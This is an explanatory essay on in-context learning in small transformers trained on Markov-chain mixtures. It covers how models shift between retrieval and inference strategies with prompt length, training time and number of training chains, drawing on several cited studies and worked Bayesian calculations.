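After training their models, Park and colleagues varied the context length n and measured the error on chains from the training set and on newly drawn chains. For K = 16 and K = 64, they plotted the error against both context length and training steps. Following the context axis at a single training step shows how one fixed set of weights responds to longer prompts.

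### Chains seen in training

On seen chains, error always falls as n grows, and it also falls with more training and with fewer chains. These curves can't show a change of strategy, because all four formulas improve on seen chains as the prompt gets longer. A model could switch from one formula to another while its error fell smoothly.

The result does rule out a switch from bigram retrieval to unigram inference as the prompt grows. Unigram inference ignores the last token, so by a rough estimate its error on a ten-state chain can't fall much below half a nat. Bigram retrieval from 16 stored chains should bring the error on a seen chain close to zero within a few dozen tokens. If the model then switched to unigram inference, its error would climb back to about half a nat, but Park and colleagues report no such climb.

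### New chains and early ascent

With K = 16 at training step 26,357, about a quarter of the way through the standard run, the model's error on a new chain first rises and then falls as the prompt gets longer. This pattern is called early ascent, and Park and colleagues also report it for K = 32. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee, reports the same pattern in regression and discrete-token prediction.

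Park and colleagues explain the curve as a change in strategy. On a short prompt, the model uses bigram retrieval, whose predictions for a new chain get worse as tokens are added. On a longer prompt, it uses unigram inference, predicting from the frequencies of the states, and the error falls.

In the earlier two-state example, retrieval's error on the new chain rose from 0.087 to 0.116 nats as the prompt grew. If the model then changed to unigram inference, it would predict 0.5 again and its error would return to 0.087 nats, no better than after one token.

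Much the same should happen with ten states. By a rough estimate, averaging 16 stored chains gives an error of about 0.55 nats on a new chain, and unigram inference on a long prompt gives about 0.5. Bigram inference would reach about 0.1 nats at 400 tokens. A curve that levels off near 0.5 nats at large n therefore fits unigram inference, while one that keeps falling toward 0.1 would point to bigram inference.

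Bigram retrieval alone might also produce a small rise and fall in error. After ten or twenty tokens, the weights may settle on a stored chain that happened to fit those few transitions. With more tokens, the weights move to the stored chain that fits best overall, which is usually a somewhat better guess. So the fall in error is evidence of a new strategy only if the error drops below that of bigram retrieval at the same n. Park and colleagues' plots of error against context length allow this comparison.

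The change in strategy can't depend on length alone. If the K = 16 model used unigram inference on every long prompt, its error on seen chains would also climb to about half a nat, but that error keeps falling. The model must therefore still use bigram retrieval, or something equally accurate, on long prompts from seen chains, and something else on long prompts from new chains. This fits Park and colleagues' suggestion that a circuit triggers bigram retrieval more readily on sequences from seen chains. The change also serves no purpose in training, because the model trains on only 16 chains and its behavior on new ones never affects the training loss.

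Some standard measurements would miss this kind of change. Park and colleagues fit their mixture weights on seen chains, where the K = 16 model would show bigram retrieval at every length beyond the first few tokens. They also map the gap between the errors on new and seen chains, and take a large gap as a sign of retrieval. This works when a model treats all prompts alike, because the inference formulas are equally accurate on seen and new chains. In the early-ascent case, the gap would stay near half a nat even after the model had changed to unigram inference on new chains.

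### Shuffled prompts and bounded efficacy

When Park and colleagues shuffle the prompt, error falls at first as the prompt gets longer, then levels off and rises slightly. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* named this pattern bounded efficacy. Park and colleagues attribute it to a change from unigram retrieval, which can still find the right stored chain in a shuffled prompt, to bigram inference, which picks up the wrong transitions.

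Suppose the model has stored two chains. In the first, the next symbol is A with probability 0.8 after A and 0.6 after B, so A makes up 75% of the sequence. In the second, those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and A makes up 50%. A long prompt from the first chain still contains about 75% A's after shuffling, so unigram retrieval picks the right chain and its error goes to zero. In the shuffled prompt, A follows either symbol about 75% of the time, so bigram inference predicts A with probability 0.75 after either one, instead of the true 0.8 and 0.6. Switching from unigram retrieval to bigram inference would therefore raise the error slightly, to 0.018 nats.

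With ten random states, a complete change would raise the loss by about half a nat if unigram retrieval had already found the right chain. Park and colleagues describe only a slight rise. Either the change was partial, or unigram retrieval was still far from identifying the right chain when it happened. The second is plausible because unigram retrieval needs many more tokens than bigram retrieval to identify a chain.

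In a long shuffled prompt, every symbol is followed by the same mix of symbols, so bigram and unigram inference make the same predictions. The model's outputs on such prompts therefore can't show which of the two it is using, and the evidence for bigram inference has to come from how the same model treats intact prompts.

It is also unclear whether the prompts came from chains seen in training. Park and colleagues write in their summary that the model retrieves the right task from a shuffled prompt, which is possible only if the chain was in the training set. But they describe the plot as showing the error on new chains, for which no stored chain is right. Retrieval explains the initial fall in error well for seen chains, but the explanation is doubtful for new ones, where retrieval normally gets worse with more tokens.

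### The direction of the change

| | Early ascent | Bounded efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New chain, intact | Shuffled |
| Strategy on short prompts | Bigram retrieval | Unigram retrieval |
| Strategy on longer prompts | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |
| Error as n grows | Rises, then falls | Falls, levels off, rises slightly |

In both cases, the model moves from retrieval to inference as the prompt gets longer, but the statistics it uses change from bigram to unigram in early ascent and from unigram to bigram in bounded efficacy. A longer prompt therefore doesn't always lead a model to use more detailed statistics.

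The model probably changes from bigram to unigram because it never learned bigram inference from its 16 training chains, even though bigram inference would predict a new chain far better. Park and colleagues find a clear bigram-inference phase only with more than about 64 chains. Gibson and colleagues put the threshold in their networks at about 94 chains. Below it, their networks go from unigram inference to retrieval during training without forming the circuit for bigram inference. A model like this still has the unigram inference it learned early in training, and it has no other way to predict a chain that it hasn't stored.

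The same reasoning suggests that bounded efficacy can occur only if the model has learned bigram inference but still uses unigram retrieval on short prompts. This requires a different combination of K and training from the one that gives early ascent.

### How K and training move the crossover

Early ascent occurs only if the model uses retrieval on short prompts from new chains, which depends strongly on the number of training chains, K. At K = 4, Park and colleagues find a very stable bigram-retrieval phase. At K = 16 and K = 32, early ascent appears once the model has trained long enough for bigram retrieval to dominate short prompts. At K = 2,048, bigram retrieval doesn't noticeably appear within the standard run, and the model uses bigram inference. Its error on a new chain should then fall steadily with n, because it doesn't retrieve a wrong chain.

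The training step has to be stated along with K because a model's strategy can change during training. The K = 64 model's error on new chains drops sharply at around 600 steps, as bigram inference appears, then climbs again as bigram retrieval slowly replaces inference. The model can therefore answer a 400-token prompt from a new chain well at about 1,000 steps and answer the same prompt poorly at the end of training.

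*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how the boundary between retrieval and inference moves. Its six-layer transformers train on mixtures of Markov chains with eight symbols, in which the next symbol depends on the last w symbols, for w up to 10. An exponent m sets the diversity of the training mixture. Retrieval gives way to inference at m of about 8.5 when w is 1, 6.1 when w is 2 and 3.3 when w is 3. Each extra symbol of history multiplies the number of rows in a transition table by eight, so each chain takes more storage, which may explain why the boundary falls. Training for 100,000 steps instead of 30,000 raises the boundary by about 1.2 for every w, so longer training slightly favors retrieval.

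These boundaries are measured in diversity, but they suggest how a crossover in prompt length n would move. Suppose a model uses retrieval on short prompts and inference on long ones, and the two are equally important at 400 tokens. If longer training strengthens retrieval relative to inference at that length, the crossover moves to a longer prompt. Adding chains would move it to a shorter one. Wurgaft and colleagues offer a reason for such shifts by treating training as a process that updates the model's preference for each predictor. The argument about the crossover assumes that the model responds in the same way to seen and new chains, which the early-ascent case contradicts. Park and colleagues also give no crossover lengths in their text to check it against.

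### Where the strategy stays the same

A model's strategy seems to change with prompt length only if the model uses at least two strategies. Well inside one phase, where one formula dominates, the model's error follows that formula's error on both seen and new chains. The model's error still changes as the prompt grows, because the formula's error changes.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, give the most direct test of a model with two inference strategies. They trained a transformer on sequences of 400 tokens, half from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains. The next symbol depends on the current symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three symbols in an order-3 chain. Every training sequence came from a freshly drawn chain, so the model couldn't memorize a fixed set of chains and retrieve from it.

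After training, Deora and colleagues varied the prompt length and measured how far the model's predictions were from those based on several kinds of counts. Bigram counts are right for an order-1 chain, while an order-3 chain requires tetragram counts, which record what followed each run of three symbols.

On order-1 prompts, the model used bigram inference at every length, and its distance to the bigram counts stayed low and nearly flat. Its distance to the tetragram counts was large on short prompts and dropped steadily because the tetragram counts changed, not the model's strategy. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so with enough data the tetragram counts converge on the bigram answer. Short prompts have too little data because with ten states there are 1,000 possible runs of three symbols, and a 300-token prompt would contain most of them once or not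 at all.

At a prompt length of 300, Deora and colleagues compare the distances from the model's predictions to the two closest kinds of counts. The relative gap between these distances is 1.618 for order-1 prompts and 1.074 for order-3 prompts, so the model clearly favors one kind of count in both cases. For order-2 prompts, which were not in the training mixture, the relative gap between trigram and tetragram counts is only 0.107, and the model doesn't clearly favor either. On order-4 prompts, the model uses tetragram counts, the most detailed statistics that its training required.

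A second model, trained on 200-token sequences from order-1 and order-2 chains, gave the same result. On average over 15 sequences from each of 250 chains, its predictions were closest to bigram counts on order-1 prompts and to trigram counts on order-2 prompts. On order-1 prompts, the gap between the two widened as the prompt got shorter. The model's strategy depended much more on which type of chain generated the prompt than on the prompt's length.

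The model's choice of strategy depends on training with both kinds of chain. When Deora and colleagues trained a model only on order-3 chains and gave it order-1 prompts, bigram counts were not the closest match to its predictions.

Order-3 prompts are the most likely to show a crossover in this setup. The tetragram counts are nearly empty at first, and the Bayesian analysis in the same paper favors the simpler hypothesis until the prompt is long enough to show the longer dependence. Deora and colleagues report that tetragram counts fit best at lengths of 200 and above, so any change from a simpler statistic would have to happen before length 200.

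### How abrupt the changes are

In their abstract, Park and colleagues describe transitions that are "at times sharp" and mention both context size and the amount of training. The sharp transitions that they document in detail occur as the number of training steps or training chains increases, not as the prompt gets longer. Error drops at around 600 training steps, when bigram inference appears. After 839 steps, error on new chains is also sharply lower for models trained on more than about 64 chains than for those trained on fewer. Gibson and colleagues also find an abrupt change from unigram to bigram inference during training.

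Park and colleagues describe the changes along n differently. They say that in early ascent, the model mixes bigram retrieval and unigram inference in proportions that depend on the context length, so the change is gradual. But they don't report how many tokens the shift takes, so we can't tell whether it takes ten or three hundred.

The retrieval circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in their full network also makes a sudden change from one token to the next unlikely, at least for bigram retrieval. Like their simplified network, this circuit uses an average over all the neighboring pairs of tokens in the prompt. In a 200-token prompt, one more pair has a weight of about 0.5% in that average. The later layers could still respond steeply to a small change in the average, so a rapid change over a few dozen tokens remains possible.

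Park and colleagues average over prompts for each point in their plots, which can hide a sudden change in strategy. If the model switched suddenly on every prompt, but at lengths spread between 50 and 150 tokens, the average error would slope smoothly between those lengths, just as it would if the change were gradual on every prompt. Telling the two apart would require extending single prompts token by token and comparing the model with the formulas at each step.

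## Why would more tokens tip a model from one strategy to another?

If one of two hypotheses about a sequence starts out far less probable than the other but predicts each new token slightly better, its small gains add up. At some length it becomes the more probable one, even though the rule for weighing the evidence never changes. Bayes' rule gives both that length and how many tokens the change takes.

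### Adding up the evidence

Two hypotheses could explain a sequence of A's and B's. Under the unigram hypothesis, each token is drawn independently, with the same unknown probability of being A. Under the bigram hypothesis, the sequence is a Markov chain with two unknown probabilities, one for staying at A and one for staying at B. All values of each unknown probability are equally likely beforehand. The first token is given under both hypotheses, and n is the number of tokens after it.

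The odds between two hypotheses are the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications in Bayes' rule into a sum:

ln(odds for bigram after n tokens) = ln(prior odds) + sum over tokens of ln[p_bigram(token) / p_unigram(token)]

Suppose the sequence comes from a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Given enough data, the bigram strategy predicts a stay with probability 0.9 and the unigram strategy with probability 0.5. Each stay then adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, to the bigram strategy's log-likelihood advantage, and each switch subtracts ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats. Since 90% of moves are stays, the advantage grows by an average of 0.37 nats per token.

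The gain is smaller at first, because the bigram hypothesis has two probabilities to estimate and the unigram hypothesis only one. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that the next-token loss used in training is equivalent to prequential coding, a compression method that encodes each token using a prediction from the tokens before it. A predictor with more to estimate does worse on the early tokens, so the total loss penalizes complexity as well as error. In a long sequence, each unknown probability adds about half of ln n to the total. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the bigram hypothesis, then

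ln(odds for bigram) ≈ −ln 1000 + 0.37n − ½ ln n

Deora and colleagues use the general form of this expression, in which each token adds a constant gain and the penalty is half the number of extra parameters times the logarithm of the prompt length.

The crossover is the point where the bigram hypothesis has a probability of one half. It would come at about 19 tokens, which is ln 1000 (6.9) divided by the gain of 0.37, but the extra parameter moves it to 23. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds, so it follows an S-shaped curve. It rises from 10% at about 17 tokens to 90% at about 29.

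If the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.6, its moves look much more like coin tosses. The gain drops to 0.02 nats per token, and the formula gives a crossover at 497 tokens.

### The exact crossover

The half-logarithm penalty is an approximation that leaves out a constant. With these priors, the exact probabilities are ratios of factorials. If the prompt has a A's and b B's after the first token, its probability under the unigram hypothesis is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Under the bigram hypothesis, each state contributes a factor of the same form, with the numbers of stays and switches from that state replacing a and b.

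For example, in AAAABBBBAA, A is followed by A four times and by B once, and B is followed by B three times and by A once. The probability of the nine tokens after the first is 4! 1!/6! × 3! 1!/5!, or 1 in 600, under the bigram hypothesis and 5! 4!/10!, or 1 in 1,260, under the unigram hypothesis. These tokens therefore favor the bigram hypothesis by only 2.1 to 1.

A more typical prompt from the 0.9 chain has 20 moves, ten from each state, with nine stays and one switch in each ten. Its probability is 1 in 12,100 under the bigram strategy and about 1 in 3.9 million under the unigram strategy, a ratio of 321 to 1. The ratio reaches 1,000 to 1 at 23 tokens, matching the approximation. For the 0.6 chain, the exact crossover is about 450 tokens. The approximation omits a constant of 0.88 nats, which at 0.02 nats per token makes a difference of more than 40 tokens.

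The approximation can be far off when there are many parameters. A ten-state chain has 81 more free probabilities under the bigram hypothesis than under the unigram one. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1, the approximation puts the crossover for a random chain above 800 tokens, while a rough estimate from the exact probabilities puts it at around 60. The approximation applies the full penalty for all 81 extra parameters from the start. But an empty row of bigram counts predicts 0.1 for every state, which early on is about as good as the unigram prediction. This may be why Deora and colleagues' model already favors tetragram counts at 200 tokens.

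All of these crossovers are calculated for prompts in which stays and switches occur in their expected proportions, but single prompts vary a lot. By a rough estimate, a typical prompt from the 0.9 chain crosses between 14 and 32 tokens. For the 0.6 chain, the crossover typically varies by more than 200 tokens in either direction. A curve averaged over many prompts therefore rises more slowly than the calculation suggests.

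### Why a smooth update can look like a jump

The probability of the bigram hypothesis rises from 10% to 90% as its log-odds go from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes 4.4 nats of evidence whatever the prior odds. Reaching the crossover takes roughly ln(prior odds) nats. The gain per token cancels out of the ratio, so the width of the change relative to the crossover is about 4.4 / ln(prior odds).

The table gives the exact crossover for each chain, with the lengths at which the probability reaches 10% and 90% in brackets.

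| Prior odds against bigram | Stay probability 0.9 | Stay probability 0.6 | Width relative to crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 23 (17 to 30) | 450 (335 to 565) | about a half |
| 1 million to 1 | 43 (37 to 49) | 810 (695 to 920) | just over a quarter |
| 1 billion to 1 | 62 (56 to 68) | 1,160 (1,050 to 1,270) | about a fifth |

The columns for the two chains have almost the same shape, although the crossovers differ by a factor of nearly 20. Further down each column, the change comes later but takes nearly the same number of tokens, so it looks more sudden on a plot that starts at zero. At odds of a billion to 1, the probability stays near zero for more than 50 tokens and then rises to 90% within about a dozen. Every token contributes the same amount of evidence on average, including those in the flat part of the curve. A sharp change along the prompt therefore doesn't show that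 the network has a separate mechanism that switches on at some length.

### Weights fixed by training, or weights that move with the prompt

The same calculation applies to retrieval and inference if a model's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × retrieval + (1 − w) × inference

Wurgaft and colleagues give a formula for w that depends on the number of training steps and training tasks but not on the prompt. Both predictors still adapt to the prompt, so the model's output changes as n grows, but the share of each stays the same. In the alternative account, w also follows Bayes' rule as the prompt grows, with each token shifting the log-odds from a starting value set by training. Deora and colleagues' analysis of Markov chains of different orders takes this form, weighting each order by its posterior probability given the prompt.

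Suppose a model has stored two chains that stay put with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and starts with w = 0.5. On long prompts, the two accounts give these probabilities for a stay:

| | Seen chain (true value 0.9) | New chain (true value 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed by training | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weights that move with the prompt | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With fixed weights, the extra loss on the new chain never falls below 0.028 nats per token (the KL divergence with the true chain as the first argument), because half of the prediction still comes from the wrong stored chain. The extra loss goes to zero if the weights move. On the seen chain, both accounts end at 0.90 because the two predictors agree.

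A model switches strategies partway through a prompt only if it starts out strongly favoring retrieval. Suppose the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 for retrieval, so w is 0.999. On the new chain, inference gains 0.15 nats per token over the best stored chain, minus a penalty for estimating two probabilities, and overtakes retrieval after about 61 tokens. On the sticky chain, inference gains nothing from its extra freedom, and the odds for retrieval rise to about 27,000 to 1 over the same 61 tokens. The same network would therefore use inference on one prompt and retrieval on another of the same length. If the weights on the two strategies were fixed, it would use retrieval on both.

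One could separate the accounts by fitting w at each context length n on prompts from new chains and plotting ln(w/(1 − w)) against n. The line stays flat unless the weights move, in which case it falls at a rate equal to the KL divergence from the true chain to the closest stored one, after a slower start while inference estimates the true chain's probabilities. The crossover should therefore come earlier for new chains that are farther from every stored chain. An error curve alone is weaker evidence, because the error of a fixed mixture dominated by retrieval could also rise and fall slightly.

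The evidence is mixed. Early ascent supports the idea that the weights on the strategies shift, since Park and colleagues' model with 16 training chains seems to rely on unigram inference for long prompts from new chains but not from seen ones. If the share of unigram inference were fixed at one half, the error on seen chains would, by a rough estimate, stay at nearly 0.2 nats, but the measured error keeps falling.

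The mixture fits suggest that the weights move only a little, because weights fitted on seen chains only slightly overestimated the error on new ones. Under full Bayesian updating, the 400 tokens of those prompts should have moved nearly all the weight to inference on new chains. The fitted weights would then have greatly overestimated the error wherever they gave retrieval a substantial share.

Wurgaft and colleagues' fits also favor fixed weights, though they don't test the alternative directly. Their formula has three free constants, and its predictions closely match the networks' outputs. In linear regression, for example, the average R² (the share of variation explained) is 0.97. But they fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks. They also fitted the three constants anew for each combination of context length, task size and network width, so the constants could absorb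 an effect of the prompt shared by all sequences of one length. They leave new tasks and changes of strategy along the prompt to future work.

The accounts can differ even on training tasks. Consider a mixture of 64 urns with eight symbols and a prompt of 128 draws, close to the setup of Wurgaft and colleagues' sequence task. By a rough estimate, learning an urn's proportions from scratch adds about 9 nats of log loss over the whole prompt, while recognizing one of 64 stored urns adds ln 64, or 4.2 nats. Starting from an even split, full Bayesian updating would reach odds of about 100 to 1 for retrieval by the end of the prompt, while a fixed weight would leave the split even.

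### Networks that weigh the evidence in the prompt

Transformers can learn to adjust the weight they give each strategy based on the prompt, if doing so improves their predictions on the training data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols, with a new chain for every sequence. The families differ in what the rows of a transition matrix have in common. An ideal predictor infers the family from the prompt and weights the three families' predictions by their posterior probabilities. After four tokens, the two-layer models lost about 0.019 bits per token more than this ideal (a bit is 0.69 nats). The four-layer models lost 0.005 bits per token more than the ideal in one run and 0.003 in the other.

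Feder and Urbanke also measured when token order becomes useful, in a comparison similar to the unigram and bigram one above. They trained one four-layer model on ordinary sequences and another on sequences with every token after the first shuffled, so the second could learn only frequencies, and tested both on ordinary sequences. When all the rows of the chain were identical, order carried no information, and the model trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse at every length measured. When the rows differed, it did better once the prompt was long enough. With strongly differing rows, its advantage was 0.263 bits at 64 tokens, close to the ideal predictor's 0.262, and grew to 0.91 bits at 1,024 tokens. These results are based on losses, and Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't prove that the network computes a posterior.

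In a third test, the right hypothesis had a prior probability of zero. Each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent chains, and the code that mapped pairs to tokens was the same throughout training. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the code at test time. The ideal predictor still used the old code, so it could never learn the true chain. After 1,024 tokens, its error was 2.30 bits and the transformer's was 2.31.

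The same holds for retrieval and inference. An observer who is certain that only the K training chains exist has infinite prior odds against any other chain, so no prompt, however long, would make the observer switch to inference on a new one. Early ascent therefore requires a network that keeps some weight on inference.

### How longer prompts justify longer memory

Choosing between unigram and bigram statistics is the simplest case of choosing how many past tokens to use. In a variable-order Markov chain, that number depends on what the tokens are. For example, with the symbols a, b and c, the next token might depend only on the last token if it is b or c, but on the last two if the last is a. This chain has five rows of probabilities, compared with nine for a chain that always uses two tokens. A model must work out from the prompt both which runs of tokens need their own row and the probabilities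 in each row.

Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, solves this problem exactly under a suitable prior. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024), the prior builds the memory as a tree. The root stands for using no past tokens. Each node either stops, with probability λ, or splits into one branch for each symbol that could have come before, up to a maximum depth D. A node stands for a suffix, which is the run of tokens at the end of the prompt so far. The algorithm works from the longest suffixes back to the root:

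W(s) = λ × E(s) + (1 − λ) × product over symbols q of W(qs)

E(s) is the probability of the tokens that followed suffix s in the prompt, if a single row generated them all. The product is the probability of the same tokens if each longer suffix qs has its own row or rows. At the maximum depth, W(s) equals E(s).

Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction for the next token is a weighted average of predictions, one for each suffix length from 0 to D. Each of these comes from smoothed counts of what followed that suffix. The log-ratio of the weights for two neighboring lengths is a prior term plus the evidence that splitting the shorter suffix improves the fit. With two symbols, a maximum depth of 1 and λ = 0.999, this is nearly the same as the earlier example with odds of 1,000 to 1, and the two weights become equal at about 23 tokens for the 0.9 chain.

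Longer suffixes occur less often, so the evidence for using them accumulates more slowly. With three symbols, each extra token of memory makes a given suffix about three times rarer, so it would need a prompt about three times as long if every split gave the same evidence per occurrence.

Zhou and colleagues use three symbols, a maximum depth of 5 and prompts of 1,536 tokens. They set λ to 0.15, which favors long memory by giving the full five-token suffix a weight of 0.85⁵, or 44%, before any data. This weight has little effect at first because a suffix that hasn't occurred has no counts, and its prediction is one third for each symbol. There are 243 five-token suffixes, so each occurs only about six times on average even in a full prompt. In this case, a longer prompt extends the memory mostly by filling in the counts for longer suffixes.

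One-layer transformers did only slightly better than unigram counts. Those with two or more layers followed context-tree weighting fairly closely over the whole prompt, and adding layers beyond about four helped little. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard method that mostly relies on one fixed memory length, did poorly.

Networks with attention but no feedforward layers also did considerably worse than full transformers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention computing averages, which are frequencies, while the right weights depend on counts. A frequency of 0.9 is much stronger evidence after a thousand occurrences than after ten. To test this explanation, they built the first two attention stages by hand and trained only the feedforward part that turns the statistics into weights. Performance fell as they removed more of the count information, though the differences between versions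 were small.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a three-layer network that doesn't use counts. In the task, each token depends on one of the last few tokens, picked at random according to probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence. The network estimates how likely each position is to have produced each token, averages these estimates over the prompt, multiplies the averages by a learned constant and converts them into weights. Transformers trained from scratch produced similar predictions and attention patterns.

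Averaged evidence stops growing as the prompt gets longer, so these weights settle at intermediate values, which suits a task that mixes several positions. A network that chose between retrieval and inference the same way would fit neither the fixed nor the fully Bayesian account. Its weights would respond to the prompt, but if the averaged evidence favored inference by 2 nats, the weight on inference would stop at 88% however many tokens followed.

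## What in training decides which strategies a model has?

A network can switch to a strategy partway through a prompt only if it learned that strategy in training. Small transformers learn the four strategies in a fairly regular order. Which ones they keep depends on the number of training chains K, the length of training and the shape of the network.

### From guessing to counting pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new Markov chain for every training sequence, so only the inference strategies could help. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on 100-token sequences, mostly from chains with two or three states.

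At first, the networks gave every state the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of unigram inference and improved only slightly for a long time. A second rapid drop took it close to the loss of bigram inference, which is the best possible. During this drop, the networks' predictions moved away from the unigram formula and closer to the bigram one. Ten networks with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the second drop came at different times.

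The same order appeared when the next state depended on the last two states. The networks then went through four stages, from uniform predictions to unigram, then bigram, then trigram counts. Networks with only one layer never got past unigram counts on the ordinary task, even after eight times as much training.

Models learn bigram inference late because it needs two layers to work together. One layer records which token came before each position, and the other finds the positions where that record matches the current token. Edelman and colleagues analyzed the first training steps of a simplified network with these two parts. The first step moves the matching part in the right direction but doesn't train the recording part to look one token back. After this step, the two parts together count unigrams. The recording part starts to weight the previous token most heavily only on the second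 step, once the matching part has begun to work.

Learning the easy strategy, which uses unigram counts, seems to delay learning the better one, which uses bigram counts. Edelman and colleagues varied the training chains between two extremes. At one extreme, the rows of the transition matrix were nearly the same, so unigram counts were close to the best predictor. At the other, both states were about equally common in the long run, so unigram counts were almost useless for prediction. Networks trained on the second kind of chain learned bigram inference much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. The experiment used only two-state chains, where it is simple to make unigram counts useless.

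### Forming at a fixed time, with a varying rival

With a fixed set of K training chains, retrieval also becomes possible. Park and colleagues find that bigram inference appears at about 600 steps whether the network trains on a moderate number of chains or 32 times as many. Gibson and colleagues also find that when it appears doesn't depend on K, provided K is above a lower threshold. This makes sense because bigram inference doesn't store chains, so learning it should be equally hard with 100 chains or 2,000.

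The time needed to learn retrieval does depend on K, because the network has to store every chain. Gibson and colleagues therefore explain the lower threshold by which strategy the network learns first. With few chains, it learns retrieval before the circuit for bigram inference forms. Retrieval then predicts the training sequences almost perfectly, so bigram inference can reduce the loss only slightly further. With more chains, retrieval takes longer to learn, and the network learns bigram inference first. The threshold is the value of K at which the two take equally long to learn.

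Park and colleagues see a threshold at about 64 chains, above which the error is nearly the same on new chains as on seen ones. They suggest that optimization limits when bigram inference appears, because it needs enough training steps whatever the data, while the data limits bigram retrieval, which appears more easily with fewer chains.

If the threshold comes from a race, anything that slows one strategy should move it. Park and colleagues changed the network and the task in several ways, and most of the results fit this prediction:

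| Change from the standard setup | Fewest chains at which bigram inference appears |
|---|---|
| None | About 64 |
| Learned position information | About 256 |
| MLPs one sixteenth as wide | 32 |
| MLPs four times as wide | More than 64 |
| Whole network four times as wide | About 1,024 |
| Two states instead of ten | Almost never appears, even at 2,048 |
| One attention head, or 16 | Little change |

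The standard network encodes positions by rotating its vectors (rotary embedding), which makes it easy to compare a token with the one just before it. A network that uses a separate learned vector for each position has to discover that relation, so bigram inference appears much later. The delay favors unigram retrieval. At K = 128, the network settles on unigram retrieval long before either bigram strategy appears.

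The network probably stores the training chains in its MLPs. Park and colleagues tried to read the rows of the training matrices from single neurons in the second layer's MLP. With K = 4 training chains, the best-matching neurons were on average 0.09 nats from rows of the training chains and 0.17 from rows of new chains. At K = 2,048, the figures were 0.17 and 0.18, so the neurons matched the training chains hardly better than new ones. Narrow MLPs should therefore limit retrieval more than inference, which explains why bigram inference persists with only 32 chains.

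The order of the bigram and unigram strategies also depends on how easily the network can access the pairs. In another variant of the same task, each token encoded the last transition as well as the current state, which required a vocabulary of 110 tokens instead of ten. Counting single tokens then amounted to counting transitions, so the network no longer had an easier but worse way to identify a chain, and the unigram-retrieval phase disappeared.

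### Width and number of states

The effect of network width depends on whether training steps or total computation is held fixed. When Park and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps, the larger networks did better on new chains, in line with a claim by Louis Kirsch and colleagues in 2022 that larger models develop more general in-context learning. When Park and colleagues instead gave every network the same amount of computation, the larger ones trained for fewer steps, and the smaller ones developed bigram inference more reliably.

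They conclude that the earlier advantage came from larger networks learning faster. The second comparison also has a problem, because networks of different widths stop at different points in training. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so it trains for about one-sixteenth as many steps. It still uses retrieval with hundreds of chains, which is strong evidence that width helps memorization. But a wider network both learns a chain in fewer steps and can store more chains, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

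The result for two-state chains is less surprising than it looks if we count the numbers the network has to store. Each two-state chain has two free probabilities, so 2,048 of them take 4,096 numbers. The ordinary threshold is 64 ten-state chains, which take 5,760 numbers, so by this measure the two-state network never reaches it.

Retrieval also works well on new chains in that setting. With 2,048 chains scattered over a square, the closest one to a new chain is typically about 0.01 away, so predicting from it is almost as good as estimating the new chain exactly. The two bigram formulas then nearly agree, so a fit can't reliably show which one the network uses. The finding that inference almost never wins is more informative at smaller K, where the formulas still differ.

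### Losing inference with more training

Networks that learn bigram inference can later lose it, an effect called transience. Park and colleagues see it mostly between K = 32 and K = 1,024. At K = 64, bigram retrieval slowly takes over after about 1,000 steps. The loss on training sequences falls smoothly throughout, so the change isn't visible in the training curve.

In one test, the prompt repeats the states 0, 1, 2, a pattern that random training chains are very unlikely to produce. A network in the bigram-inference phase continues it without error. With more training, the same network loses this ability and predicts from the stored chain with the most similar transitions, so its accuracy falls back to a third. Because the test uses a single pattern, it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

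Generalization is temporary because bigram retrieval is the best predictor for the chains in the training mixture. Bigram inference is nearly as good on long contexts, but it has to estimate each chain anew. As training continues, the network can still reduce its loss slightly by memorizing, and nothing in the training data penalizes it for doing badly on other chains. Gibson and colleagues call this temporary generalization a form of overfitting.

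They also measure how long it lasts. If K₂ is an upper threshold on the number of chains, the number of steps between the arrival of bigram inference and its replacement by bigram retrieval follows

duration ∝ 1 / (K₂ − K)²

The exponent of 2 is approximate and comes from observation. As K approaches K₂, the duration grows without limit. If K₂ were 1,000, a network trained on 900 chains would keep bigram inference 25 times as long as one trained on 500, and a network trained on 950 would keep it 100 times as long as the one trained on 500. Above K₂, the network would keep bigram inference however long it trained.

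Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold, K₂, to a limit on what the network can represent. Their analysis of individual chains suggests that above K₂ the network can't reliably store and retrieve any of them, rather than memorizing as many as fit and ignoring the rest. A limit of this general size is plausible, since networks like these have on the order of 100,000 weights and 2,048 ten-state chains take 184,320 numbers. A sharp limit is harder to establish, because a network just below K₂ is predicted to need more training than is practical before it looks different from one above K₂. Park and colleagues see no noticeable bigram retrieval at K = 2,048, which could mean either that the network can't store the chains or that it needs more training.

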